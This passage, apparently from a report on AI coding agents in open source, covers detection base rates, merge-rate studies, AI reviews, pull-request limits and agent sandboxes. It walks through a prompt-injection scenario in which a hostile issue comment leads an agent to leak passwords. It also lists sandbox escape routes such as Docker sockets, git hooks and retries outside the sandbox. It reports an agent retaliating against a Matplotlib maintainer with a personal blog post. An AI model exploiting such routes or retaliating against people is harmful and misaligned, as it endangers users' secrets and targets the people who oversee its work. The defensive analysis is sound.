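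### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a project has a detector that catches 90 per cent of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. That is somewhat better than AgenTag's best result. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 pull requests.

| | 300 from agents | 100 from agents | 50 from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests flagged | 270 | 90 | 45 |
| Human pull requests flagged | 35 | 45 | 47 or 48 |
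| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 67% | 49% |

If *p* is the agents' share of all pull requests, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The detector's error rates are the same in all three columns. But when agents send only 50 of the 1,000 pull requests, the detector correctly flags 90 per cent of those 50, or 45, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 that people send, or about 48.

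A project that rejected every flagged pull request would then turn away more human work than agent work. AgenTag may do worse than the detector in this example. It rated 10.5 per cent of the supposedly human pull requests as more likely an agent's than a person's, though some of them were agent work. If a detector wrongly flagged human pull requests at that rate, only about 31 per cent of its flags in the last column would be correct.

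Bans are riskier still, because regular contributors go through the check many times. Someone who submits 20 handwritten pull requests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag at the 5 per cent rate, if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a person whose normal writing resembles an agent's would be flagged repeatedly. A maintainer might take the repeated flags as confirmation, and the contributor would struggle to prove that no agent was involved. If a project put people on a shared list like Ghostty's because of such flags, other projects that use the list could repeat the mistake.

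A flag can still be a reason to read a change closely or ask about it. A commit trailer is better evidence than a score because the maintainer can point to it and the contributor can explain it.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how many pull requests agents sent than for identifying which ones. If a project knew that its detector had the error rates in this example, and it flagged 305 of 1,000 pull requests, the project could estimate that agents had sent about 300, but it wouldn't know which 300. The estimate would be wrong if the error rates differed in that project, and measuring them would require a set of pull requests whose authorship someone had verified.

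### Gaps in the tests

Such verified sets are rare, and Ghaleb's agent examples all came from work that AIDev could already identify. People who hide their use of agents may give them different tasks or rewrite the agents' descriptions. The fintech start-up's transcripts show one way to get better data, since researchers could test a detector on unmarked pull requests that they know came from agents.

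The problem is greatest for Claude Code, which often works under a developer's own account. AIDev identifies its pull requests by the co-author line, so a program that can read this line is partly reproducing AIDev's label. Using only the text of pull requests and commits, AgenTag had an F1 of 0.72 for Claude Code when Ghaleb left the labels in and 0.45 when he removed them. Without the labels, Claude Code was the hardest agent to recognise.

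Many pull requests also combine agent and human work, so a detector that labels each one either "agent" or "human" can't describe them properly. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that developers added their own commits to 4,339 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, nearly two thirds.

Agents also change, and an update could suddenly end a habit such as Copilot's "Initial plan" commit. When Ghaleb trained the text-only version on the earlier 70 per cent of pull requests and tested it on the rest, the unweighted average score across the five agents fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The collection covered only about seven months and ended in the summer of 2025, so these tests don't show how well AgenTag would recognise the agents of late 2026.

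People can also remove traces on purpose. AgenTag still recognised most agents after Ghaleb removed their labels, but he did not test it on contributors trying to pass off an agent's work as their own.

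## What do maintainers do differently when a contribution is labelled?

How maintainers treat contributors who admit using an agent affects whether contributors hide it. Maintainers merge openly marked agent pull requests less often than human ones. But the marked requests contain different code and often come from a different account, so the gap in merge rates doesn't show how much the label itself matters.

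### How often do maintainers merge marked work?

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 human ones by the same authors in the same projects. Because the authors were the same, the gap in merge rates can't come from agents having less trusted users. It could still come from the code. The researchers found the agent pull requests by searching descriptions for "Generated with Claude Code", so every one had a label, but they also differed from the human ones in other ways:

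| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| More than one purpose (sample of merged requests) | 39.9% | 12.2% |

A maintainer who dislikes long pull requests that do several things at once would have rejected more of Claude Code's work even without noticing the label. Some of the "human" pull requests may also have involved an AI tool that left no footer. The stated reasons for rejection don't show whether the label affected decisions, because 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests had none. Distrust of AI-generated code was the stated reason for only one, which the contributor had withdrawn.

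In many projects, whoever reviews an agent's work already knows where it came from. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9 per cent of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and added commits. Maintainers merged 81.2 per cent of the pull requests that had one reviewer and 80.3 per cent of those that involved several people.

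*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) uses the term "solo-developer agentic workflow" for one person reviewing and committing. If that developer also gave the agent its task, they learn nothing new from a label. Merge rates from such projects are therefore weak evidence of how maintainers treat labelled work from strangers.

Many agent pull requests also receive no recorded review or comment from anyone else. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 39.7 per cent of agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. That figure overstates outside attention because Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so a comment from the person who started the agent counts as coming from someone else.

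### Who submits the agent's work?

Barrak and colleagues compared openly disclosed agents with "silent" ones, which leave traces only in the commits. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged infrastructure pull requests from disclosed agents 10.4 percentage points less often than those from humans. The gap for silent agents was 4.0 points. Both figures account for the size of the change, and a further analysis found that the type of change didn't explain the gaps either.

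The difference was especially large for Copilot. Maintainers merged 86.6 per cent of pull requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits, but only 70.3 per cent of those that Copilot opened itself. This 16-point gap may be due to developers submitting better work rather than to maintainers' reactions to a visible agent.

For example, Mara might give Copilot ten tasks, of which it completes eight well. If Copilot opens its own pull requests, her colleague sees all ten, merges eight and closes two, for a merge rate of 80 per cent. If Mara checks the results first, she discards the two failures and submits the other eight under her own name, and her colleague merges them all, for a rate of 100 per cent. The rate is 20 points higher under Mara's name, even though the agent did the same work and the colleague judges labelled and unlabelled work the same way.

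The figures for Claude fit this explanation. Claude Code normally opens pull requests through the developer's account, whether or not the description credits it. Maintainers merged 89.8 per cent of the pull requests that credited Claude and 88.3 per cent of those that did not, so the credit seems to have made little difference when a person's name stayed on the pull request. These are raw rates, however, and the two groups may have come from different projects.

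Maintainers probably reject some contributions because they are labelled. Barrak and colleagues read 60 rejected agent pull requests of the kinds that did worst. Maintainers had closed four of them explicitly because an agent had produced the work, and all four came from disclosed agents. The researchers could find no reason for the rejection of another 27.

### The same code with and without a label

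To isolate a label's effect, researchers must show people the same code and change only its stated origin. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 447 software engineers in an organisation where AI use was routine. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with a disclosure of AI use in the commit message and a label giving the author's seniority. The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how effective the engineers thought the code was or how competent they thought the author was, but the seniority label affected both judgements.

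Other recent studies cited by Butler and colleagues found that reviewers rated identical work lower on competence when its author disclosed AI use. The penalty was largest for authors from already marginalised groups. The setting may explain the different results, since a disclosure reveals little about an author in a workplace where everyone uses AI. An open-source maintainer who has spent the week closing bad AI patches may react more strongly. The engineers also rated short pieces of code instead of deciding what to merge, and a note that a colleague used AI is different from a pull request by an unknown agent.

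*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about human- and AI-authored pull requests of the same types, telling them to assume that the automated tests had passed. The paper warns against treating differences in the answers as effects of authorship, because the questions about AI put more emphasis on human explanations and participants knew which comparison the study was making.

### When the reviewer is an agent too

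Agents also review pull requests, including other agents' work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found at least one AI review on 248,641 of 2.83 million agent-authored pull requests (8.8 per cent). In 166,442 cases, Copilot had reviewed its own work. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Among those with a recorded review, the reviewers were:

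| Reviewers | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

People left a recorded review on 42 per cent of the reviewed agent pull requests and 47 per cent of the human ones. Their comments differed more. About 26 per cent of those on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6 per cent on human ones. A visible agent account makes this practical. If Copilot opens the date fix, Mara's colleague can ask Copilot for another test, but if an agent submits it through Mara's account, the colleague has to ask Mara.

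Automated reviews need labels because people treat a review as evidence that someone has checked the code. If Mara's colleague lets an agent approve the date fix through her account, the project's record shows that two people supported a change that neither may have read. A rule requiring one approval from someone other than the author would not prevent this. Researchers face the same problem when they use GitHub reviews to study human decisions. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could find the main review tools because these post under their own bot accounts, but had no data on whether people reviewed the same pull requests.

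An agent reviewing code might also miss mistakes it tends to make itself. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb raise this possibility but could not test it, because they didn't know which models the products used or which pull requests contained faults. They found no sign that products reviewed their own pull requests less critically. Three of the four products they compared left, on average, 58 to 65 per cent more comments on their own pull requests than on other agents'. A minority of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of that difference.

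Maintainers can still find AI reviews useful. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he explains that he runs reviews by Claude and ChatGPT before he reads a patch line by line. He credits the reviews with finding design flaws that would take him hours to trace, but he remains responsible for deciding what to merge.

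### When maintainers add the label

Some maintainers mark contributions as "slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated material. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched the titles and platform labels of pull requests in 10,000 popular repositories. They found 1,786 that maintainers had flagged as slop, in only 76 repositories. Maintainers closed 97.9 per cent without merging, half of them within about six hours.

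Maintainers often put "slop" on work they have already decided to reject, so the 2 per cent figure does not show how likely labelled AI work is to succeed. A contributor, by contrast, adds an Assisted-by line before anyone has judged the patch. The flagged pull requests were also not unusually big. The typical one had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools.

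The researchers also recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. Transformers, a library of AI models from the company Hugging Face, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, together supplied 42 per cent of the collection. The table shows some of the reasons with and without these two projects. A pull request can have more than one reason.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
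|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |
| Contained an explicit AI signature | 7 | 5 |

Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests, but their table lists only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. Maintainers relied on a general impression in 117 cases and cited explicit AI signatures in only seven. Leaving out a label therefore doesn't protect a contributor from suspicion, and it can break a project's rules. In at least one project, a contributor violated an AI policy that required disclosure.

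Only 13.9 per cent of the flagged pull requests disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't show whether disclosure made a flag more likely. To find out, we would need to know what share of the unflagged AI-assisted pull requests disclosed AI use at the start. If that share were also about 14 per cent, disclosure would have made no difference to the risk of being flagged.

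### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib rejected an agent's patch because the project reserves certain issues for human contributors. Danjou recounts in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that the agent, which he calls OpenClaw, had submitted the patch to make the library faster. After the rejection, the agent researched the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post that called him insecure and territorial.

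The maintainer could apply the rule because he knew the contributor was an agent. He did not have to find a fault in the patch or prove that it would be hard to maintain. If the agent had worked under a person's name, the maintainer might have reviewed the patch as usual and perhaps merged it, leaving one fewer task for the people the project wanted to help. Because the agent's identity was visible, readers could also connect the blog post with the rejected patch and judge the attack accordingly.

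But that identity gave the maintainer no power over what the agent did outside the project. He could close the pull request and the project could block the account, but neither would remove a post from another website. An agent's name also doesn't identify the person who runs it. GitHub's terms hold that person responsible for a machine account, but someone who sees only the account may not know whom to ask for a correction or an apology.

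Danjou describes the agent as acting autonomously. A post under an agent's name isn't enough to establish this, because the operator could have asked for the research, approved the text or known nothing about either. A session log might settle the question, but the operator or the company running the agent would have to release it. To hold someone responsible, a project would need a named person behind the bot account as well as a label on the patch.

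### Limits on who may contribute

Labels let maintainers distinguish between kinds of work, but somebody still has to look at each pull request. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that AI has made pull requests easier to create without making them much quicker for people to review. GitHub has therefore given maintainers settings that depend on the sender and ignore how the code came about:

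- **Closing the door.** In February, GitHub (2026) described a setting that allows only collaborators to open pull requests, and another that turns pull requests off.
- **Capping the number.** In June, GitHub (2026) announced a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.
- **Covering several projects.** GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains how an organisation can apply the limit to all its repositories.

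A cap works well against one person who sends 30 patches in an afternoon, but less well against many people who each send one. The 1,786 pull requests in the slop study came from 1,074 authors, so even a lifetime limit of one per person would have let through 1,074, or 60 per cent. GitHub's limit is looser, because a contributor can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes the last one. It could still have stopped some of the 52 pull requests that the most prolific author opened.

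Other projects have gone further. RedMonk reports that Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing software tldraw, decided to close all outside pull requests automatically. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes a milder policy at Flue, a framework for building agents, where maintainers close every outside pull request but turn it into an issue or a discussion so that users can still report bugs and suggest fixes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and 12 of them favoured restricting who may submit one.

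Some maintainers who distrust outside agents rely heavily on their own. By late June, Vercel's AI SDK, a software library, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. The company set up agents to reproduce bugs and to write and review fixes. Four weeks later, according to MacManus, Vercel claimed that the agents wrote 25 to 35 per cent of the pull requests it merged. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says his team learns to trust a particular agent set-up by seeing how often it has succeeded. The team has no such record for an unknown agent working through a stranger's account.

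Newcomers bear much of the burden of these restrictions. If a project allows only one contribution at a time, a person who has sent a careful fix must wait for the maintainers before sending another. If it accepts contributions only from collaborators, a newcomer can't send any. Some maintainers also treat a new account as a warning sign. Raskin and colleagues found a bot at Transformers that flagged people for having a new account or copying many repositories within a day. They also cite a contribution that was closed under the project's rule against first-time contributors using AI.

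The number of people wrongly turned away is unknown. Only 4.1 per cent of the contributors in the slop study protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance, but this is weak evidence because a newcomer whose work disappears within six hours may leave without protesting. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reports on a discussion among fifteen maintainers. One of them had told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, when the contributor had written it themselves the night before.

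Maintainers who judge code by its sender can also misjudge it. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, the author's seniority changed how reviewers rated identical work, although the AI disclosure did not. Agents also make a contribution history easier to manufacture. Wasser has heard of people who use agents to build up an account's reputation with valid contributions before using the account to cause harm. She banned an apparent agent from a project she maintains after it sent dozens of pull requests and frivolous "reviews" within hours.

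A small library can choose a less strict limit. If Mara and her colleague receive three outside pull requests a month, they can read them all, and a new contributor may become a third maintainer. A cap of two would protect them from a sudden surge in pull requests without excluding anyone who sends a single fix. A project with hundreds of unread pull requests has less choice, since its newcomers may already be waiting months for an answer.

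### Why contributors stay silent

De Icaza tried to contribute a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. He says the project rejected it under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 similar improvements, which it can keep in its own copy of the software. In his view, such rules penalise honest contributors and encourage others to pretend that they typed everything by hand. He accepts, though, that Godot's volunteers need protection from people who submit code they don't understand. This is only his account of the dispute.

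Suppose maintainers would merge a share *d* of a contributor's pull requests if they carried an AI label and a larger share *s* of the same pull requests if they did not, but would reject any in which they discovered undisclosed AI use. The contributor would get more work merged by omitting the label as long as the chance of discovery was below 1 − *d*/*s*. With merge rates of 70 and 80 per cent, that threshold is 12.5 per cent. If a project rejects all labelled AI work, *d* is zero, so omitting the label gets more work merged unless the maintainers discover every case.

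Most contributors care about more than getting patches merged, and many disclose because they think it is right. A lasting penalty, such as a ban from the project, also makes it riskier not to disclose. But as long as detectors make many mistakes, maintainers can't catch many more undisclosed contributions without also accusing people who wrote their own code. They have more control over how they treat disclosed work. If they promise it the same review as any other work, and keep that promise, contributors have less to gain from not disclosing.

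Maintainers who object to agents on principle may not want to credit them. One participant in Wasser's discussion redid minor bot-generated fixes by hand to avoid crediting an agent, so the project's history did not show that an agent had found them.

Contributors who hide an agent behind their own account also give it their own access, unless they restrict it.

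## How does a sandbox limit an agent's files, processes and network?

An agent on Mara's laptop normally runs under her user account, as her code editor does, so it can open any file she can, start any program and send data anywhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use all the files, credentials and network connections in its environment.

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask first. Before Claude Code runs the library's tests, it can show Mara the command and wait for her approval. But running the tests also runs code from every package they load, and Mara can't tell from the command whether one of those packages will read the private SSH keys she uses to log in to other machines.

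A sandbox limits what a command can do while it is running. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent's own program checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox. Agent Safehouse's *GitHub Copilot CLI* (2026) reports that Copilot's command-line agent still relied entirely on permission checks in March, so a bug in the agent could have bypassed them. GitHub released a preview of a local sandbox for it in June.

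### Files

On a Mac, both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that applies a written policy to a program. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified policy for Codex. For Mara's library, its main rules would look like this:

```
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/mara/date-library"))
```

The first line blocks everything the other lines don't allow. The second lets commands read any file on the laptop, and the third lets them change files only in the library's folder.

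On Linux, the bubblewrap tool can do the same by giving the command its own view of the disk, where only the project is writable. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, instead lets a program give up access to files before it runs something risky.

Broad read access keeps development tools working, because a test run may need programs and libraries from many folders. However, it also lets the agent read Mara's SSH keys, as well as her private repository if she keeps a copy on the same laptop.

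Write access to a single folder can also be risky, because other programs may later run its contents. A git hook, for example, is a script in the project's folder that git runs automatically, such as before each commit. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, Mara's next commit outside the sandbox would run it with all her permissions. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing git hooks, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, even inside a writable folder.

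A rule like this can't protect the date parser, because the agent has to edit it. If Mara later runs the edited code in an ordinary terminal, the sandbox doesn't restrict it.

### Processes and system calls

A command can start other commands, as when a test runner starts Python, which starts a compiler. These child processes inherit the sandbox's limits, so a script can't escape them just by launching another program.

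Programs open files and network connections through system calls to the kernel. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can refuse some of these calls. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access.

A sandboxed program may also bypass its limits by sending commands to an unrestricted program. Docker, which runs software in isolated environments called containers, accepts commands through a local connection called a Unix socket. A sandboxed program that can reach this socket can use Docker to open files that the sandbox blocks. On Linux, Claude Code blocks such sockets only with an optional seccomp filter. On macOS, Anthropic blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one application control another, for a similar reason.

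Some parts of an agent may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead. It also doesn't cover local MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect an agent to other tools or data. If Mara blocks shell commands from reading her private repository, she still needs a separate permission rule to block the built-in file-reading tool.

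Copilot's sandbox covers local MCP servers by default, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Claude Code users can get wider coverage by running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

### Network addresses

Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the internet. They have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted connections. Suppose the tests need a package from PyPI, the main Python package registry:

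1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`.
2. The proxy looks up that name in Mara's allowlist.
3. The list starts empty, so in the usual interactive mode Claude Code asks her whether to permit the address.
4. If she agrees, the proxy opens the connection. She can approve the address for this session or for future ones too.

The proxy relies on the domain name the command gives it. By default, it does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect the data the command sends. Anthropic warns that a hostile program might use a permitted name to reach a different site behind the same hosting service (domain fronting). A custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can give stronger protection, but Mara would have to set it up and make her tools trust its certificate.

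### Credentials

A thief can use a stolen password or token from another computer, even if the sandbox stops the agent from using it. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can by default read SSH keys and saved credentials for Amazon's cloud service. They also inherit environment variables, the named values that programs often use to pass tokens to one another.

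Mara could block access to these credentials, but then the agent couldn't use them to upload her fix. A credential proxy lets the agent use a token without seeing it. GitHub's local sandbox does this by default for git and for `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The command receives a placeholder and includes it in a request to GitHub. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only if the request is going to an approved address, so a command that sent the placeholder elsewhere wouldn't reveal the token.

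Claude Code can do something similar, but Mara would have to choose the credentials and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

Hiding a token doesn't reduce its permissions. Copilot's proxy adds the real `gh` token to `api.github.com` requests for any repository, so an agent could use a broad token to open Mara's private repository without seeing the token. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* also warns that masking doesn't hide secrets in ordinary credential files.

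### Containers and small virtual machines

Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap restrict programs that run directly on the host computer. A container gives the agent its own files and installed programs but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly and use little memory.

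| | What it shares with the host | How a program could escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, Landlock or bubblewrap | The kernel, installed programs and permitted files | A gap in the policy or a flaw in the kernel | Little setup; some file operations may be slower |
| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | A configuration mistake or a flaw in the kernel | Someone has to build and maintain the environment |
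| MicroVM | The physical hardware, through a hypervisor, and any shared folders | A flaw in the hypervisor or an unsafe connection to the host | Its own kernel and some reserved memory |

The University of Cambridge notes in its guide to Docker's agent sandboxes that programs have escaped from containers through kernel flaws. A program in a microVM would first have to break out of the virtual machine. Landlock's protection also depends on the kernel version. The policy in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* uses the newest Landlock features that the host's kernel supports, so the same policy may be weaker on a computer with an older kernel.

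Containers are a poor fit if the agent has to start containers itself, for example to test software against a database. This usually requires a privileged mode that greatly weakens the isolation, as explained by Docker, which sells agent sandboxes. In January, Docker (2026) moved these sandboxes to microVMs, each of which can run its own copy of Docker.

Little has been published about how sandboxes affect performance. Anthropic calls its local sandbox's performance overhead "minimal", and the programming blog the-gigi (2026) describes microVMs as close to containers in start-up time and memory use, but neither description is a measurement. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the local sandbox takes the least effort to set up on one's own machine, containers take medium to high effort, and virtual machines take the most.

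A stronger barrier does not stop a program from using the access it has been given. If Mara shares her whole home folder with a microVM and gives it open internet access, a program inside can read her SSH keys and send them elsewhere without escaping the microVM.

### The date fix on Mara's laptop

The three main local agents have quite different defaults. The table shows what their sandboxes allow shell commands to do.

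| | Claude Code | Copilot's command-line agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start? | No | No | Yes |
| Readable files | Almost the whole computer | The repository, temporary folders, and selected system and developer-tool files | All files, in Vaughan's simplified policy for macOS |
| Writable files | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder, git's records, temporary folders and some caches | The active workspace |
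| Internet access | None until the user approves an address | Any address | None |

Once Mara turns their sandboxes on, Claude Code can read her files widely but has to ask before it connects to a new address, while Copilot can connect anywhere but can't read her whole home folder.

Suppose the stranger's comment on the date bug leads Claude Code to look for the private settings file, and Mara has a copy in another folder. A sandboxed command can read that copy. If the comment also leads the agent to try sending the file to an unfamiliar website, Mara gets a request to approve the address and can refuse. But she would get no such request if the agent put the passwords in the pull request, because she has probably approved GitHub already. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can open a route for stolen data.

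The command may not need the network to leak the passwords. It could copy them into a test file in the library's folder, where it has permission to write. If Mara then uploads the branch without reading that file, she publishes the passwords.

Copilot's sandbox would block the same command from reading the private copy unless Mara had granted access to that folder. But by default, commands in the sandbox can read the settings of developer tools, including any package-registry tokens saved there. A malicious comment could contain instructions to send one of those tokens to the stranger's website. The sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from doing so if outbound access were on and no rules limited which hosts it could reach.

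Network limits also depend on file limits, because restricting a program's network access is of little use if that program can leave code for an unrestricted program to run. Suppose Mara lets Claude Code write anywhere but connect only to `pypi.org`. A hostile command could add instructions to the startup file that her terminal reads whenever she opens a new window. Those instructions would then run outside the sandbox and could send her files anywhere.

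For this bug fix, Mara could set much tighter limits than the defaults. Claude Code's sandbox can block shell commands from reading her home folder, except for the library. She would also need to restrict the built-in file tools. The date parser's tests can run offline once their packages are installed, so she could leave network access blocked, inspect the changes and upload them herself.

### The same fix in a hosted environment

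Mara could instead assign the issue to Copilot's cloud agent. The agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers, so its commands can't open the SSH keys or other files on her laptop. It needs a copy of the date library, which it can edit before proposing the changes in a pull request.

By default, a firewall restricts which internet addresses it can reach. GitHub always permits certain hosts that Copilot needs to work with the platform. It also turns on a recommended allowlist covering:

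- package servers for common Linux distributions
- container registries such as Docker Hub
- package registries for popular programming languages
- certificate authorities, which programs use to check secure connections
- download servers for browsers used in automated tests

GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of the allowlist reference, lists more than 200 entries, so Mara's tests can install Python packages without her having to approve it.

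If the agent tries to reach any other address, the firewall blocks the request and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request description, or to a comment if the pull request already exists. The warning shows the address and the command that made the request. Mara's colleague would see an attempt to contact a stranger's server even if the code looked harmless, but she would get no warning about data sent to a permitted address.

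Data could leave the sandbox by several permitted routes. The most obvious is the pull request. Some package registries also accept uploads, so if an attacker supplied an account on one, an agent could in principle publish stolen data there as a package. The firewall would need to distinguish uploads from downloads to prevent this while still letting the tests install what they need.

| | Claude Code with its local sandbox on | Copilot's cloud agent |
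|---|---|---|
| What commands can read | The library and most other files on the laptop | The library and anything else placed in the hosted environment |
| What commands can write | The library's folder and a temporary folder | The temporary environment |
| Where they can connect | Addresses Mara has approved | GitHub's required hosts and the allowlist |
| How data could still get out | GitHub, once approved, or a file that Mara uploads | The pull request, or a permitted service that accepts uploads |

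In this example, the hosted agent exposes much less of Mara's data, mainly because it doesn't run on her laptop. If she gave the hosted environment a password for her private repository, much of that advantage would disappear.

### Who controls the firewall, and what does it miss?

Since July 2025, GitHub has let repository administrators add hosts, remove the recommended allowlist or turn the firewall off. In April 2026, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* gave organisations control of these settings across all their repositories. An organisation can decide each setting for its repositories, add its own addresses and stop repositories from adding more. By default, each repository chooses whether to use the firewall and the recommended allowlist.

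An administrator who has to add an address can keep the exception narrow by entering a full web address, which permits only one section of one site. Entering a domain such as `packages.example.org` permits that domain and all its subdomains, and turning off the firewall permits every host.

GitHub lists three limitations:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. MCP servers and processes started by the project's setup steps are outside it.
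- It works only inside the environment that GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs, provides for the agent.
- Sophisticated attacks may get around it.

The setup steps matter most for Mara. If she adds a step that starts a helper service, the firewall doesn't restrict that service. GitHub says the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution.

OpenAI's hosted version of Codex blocks more network access. According to OpenAI, a setup phase uses the internet to install packages, and the agent then works offline unless the user permits otherwise. Before the agent starts, Codex also removes the secrets configured for the environment. Working offline suits the date fix, which needs no new packages, but would be awkward for a task in which the agent discovers halfway through that it needs one.

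Anthropic's cloud sessions access the network through a proxy with an allowlist. A second proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential.

Mara can't control these settings for an outside contributor's agent, because the contributor chooses where it runs and what it can reach. She can ask for a sandbox in her guidelines, but a pull request from a person's account doesn't show whether the agent ran in one. A sandbox mainly protects the contributor's own files, so Mara still has to treat the submitted code as untrusted.

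### Why do people switch the limits off?

Strict limits interrupt useful work. A package may need a file from an address that isn't on the allowlist, or a test may need a database that the sandbox can't reach. The agent may then waste time trying to fix code that isn't broken.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that people who repeatedly click "approve" can start paying less attention to what they approve. A sandbox can reduce the number of permission requests because commands that stay inside its boundary need no separate approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use.

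That figure comes from Anthropic and describes its own product, and her experience could differ. It measures how often users are interrupted, not how many attacks are prevented. Still, eight requests about unfamiliar addresses are more likely to get her attention than 50 mostly about routine tests.

Some tools also fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. The documented workarounds vary a great deal in how much protection they remove:

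| Problem | Workaround | What Mara gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tests using the JavaScript tool Jest hang | Turn off its file-watching helper | No sandbox protection |
| Git can't upload over SSH on a Mac | Use HTTPS instead | No sandbox protection, but she needs another credential |
| The same git problem, if she must keep SSH | Run git's network commands outside the sandbox | Those commands can reach any host |
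| `gh` can't verify secure connections on a Mac | Run it outside the sandbox | It has full access and its stored credentials |
| Docker commands fail | Run selected ones outside the sandbox | Those commands have her full access |

Mara can fix the Jest or git problem without weakening the sandbox, but someone rushing to fix a failing upload may choose the broadest exception that works and then forget about it. A project's own settings file can also exempt commands from Claude Code's sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. Exempted commands still go through the normal permission checks.

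Both Claude Code and Copilot let the agent ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, Mara sees a prompt before the rerun unless an earlier rule always allows that command. If she once allowed every `curl` command, which transfers data over the internet, a blocked transfer could run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. She can turn these retries off.

In Copilot, an approved retry also bypasses the proxy that hides credentials, so the command can read the real values in its environment. The same prompt may include an option to disable the sandbox for the rest of the session. This is convenient when the sandbox keeps causing failures, but it removes the limits from every later command as well as the one that failed.

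The products also behave differently if the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs the command without one, while GitHub's desktop Copilot app won't run it if the computer can't enforce the requested limits. Claude Code's default lets Mara keep working, but if her machine lacks a component the sandbox needs, she may think she's protected when she isn't. A setting makes Claude Code stop instead.

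For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI says Codex can also send some approval requests to a reviewer agent. This interrupts the user less often, but it means another AI model decides whether some actions may cross the sandbox boundary.

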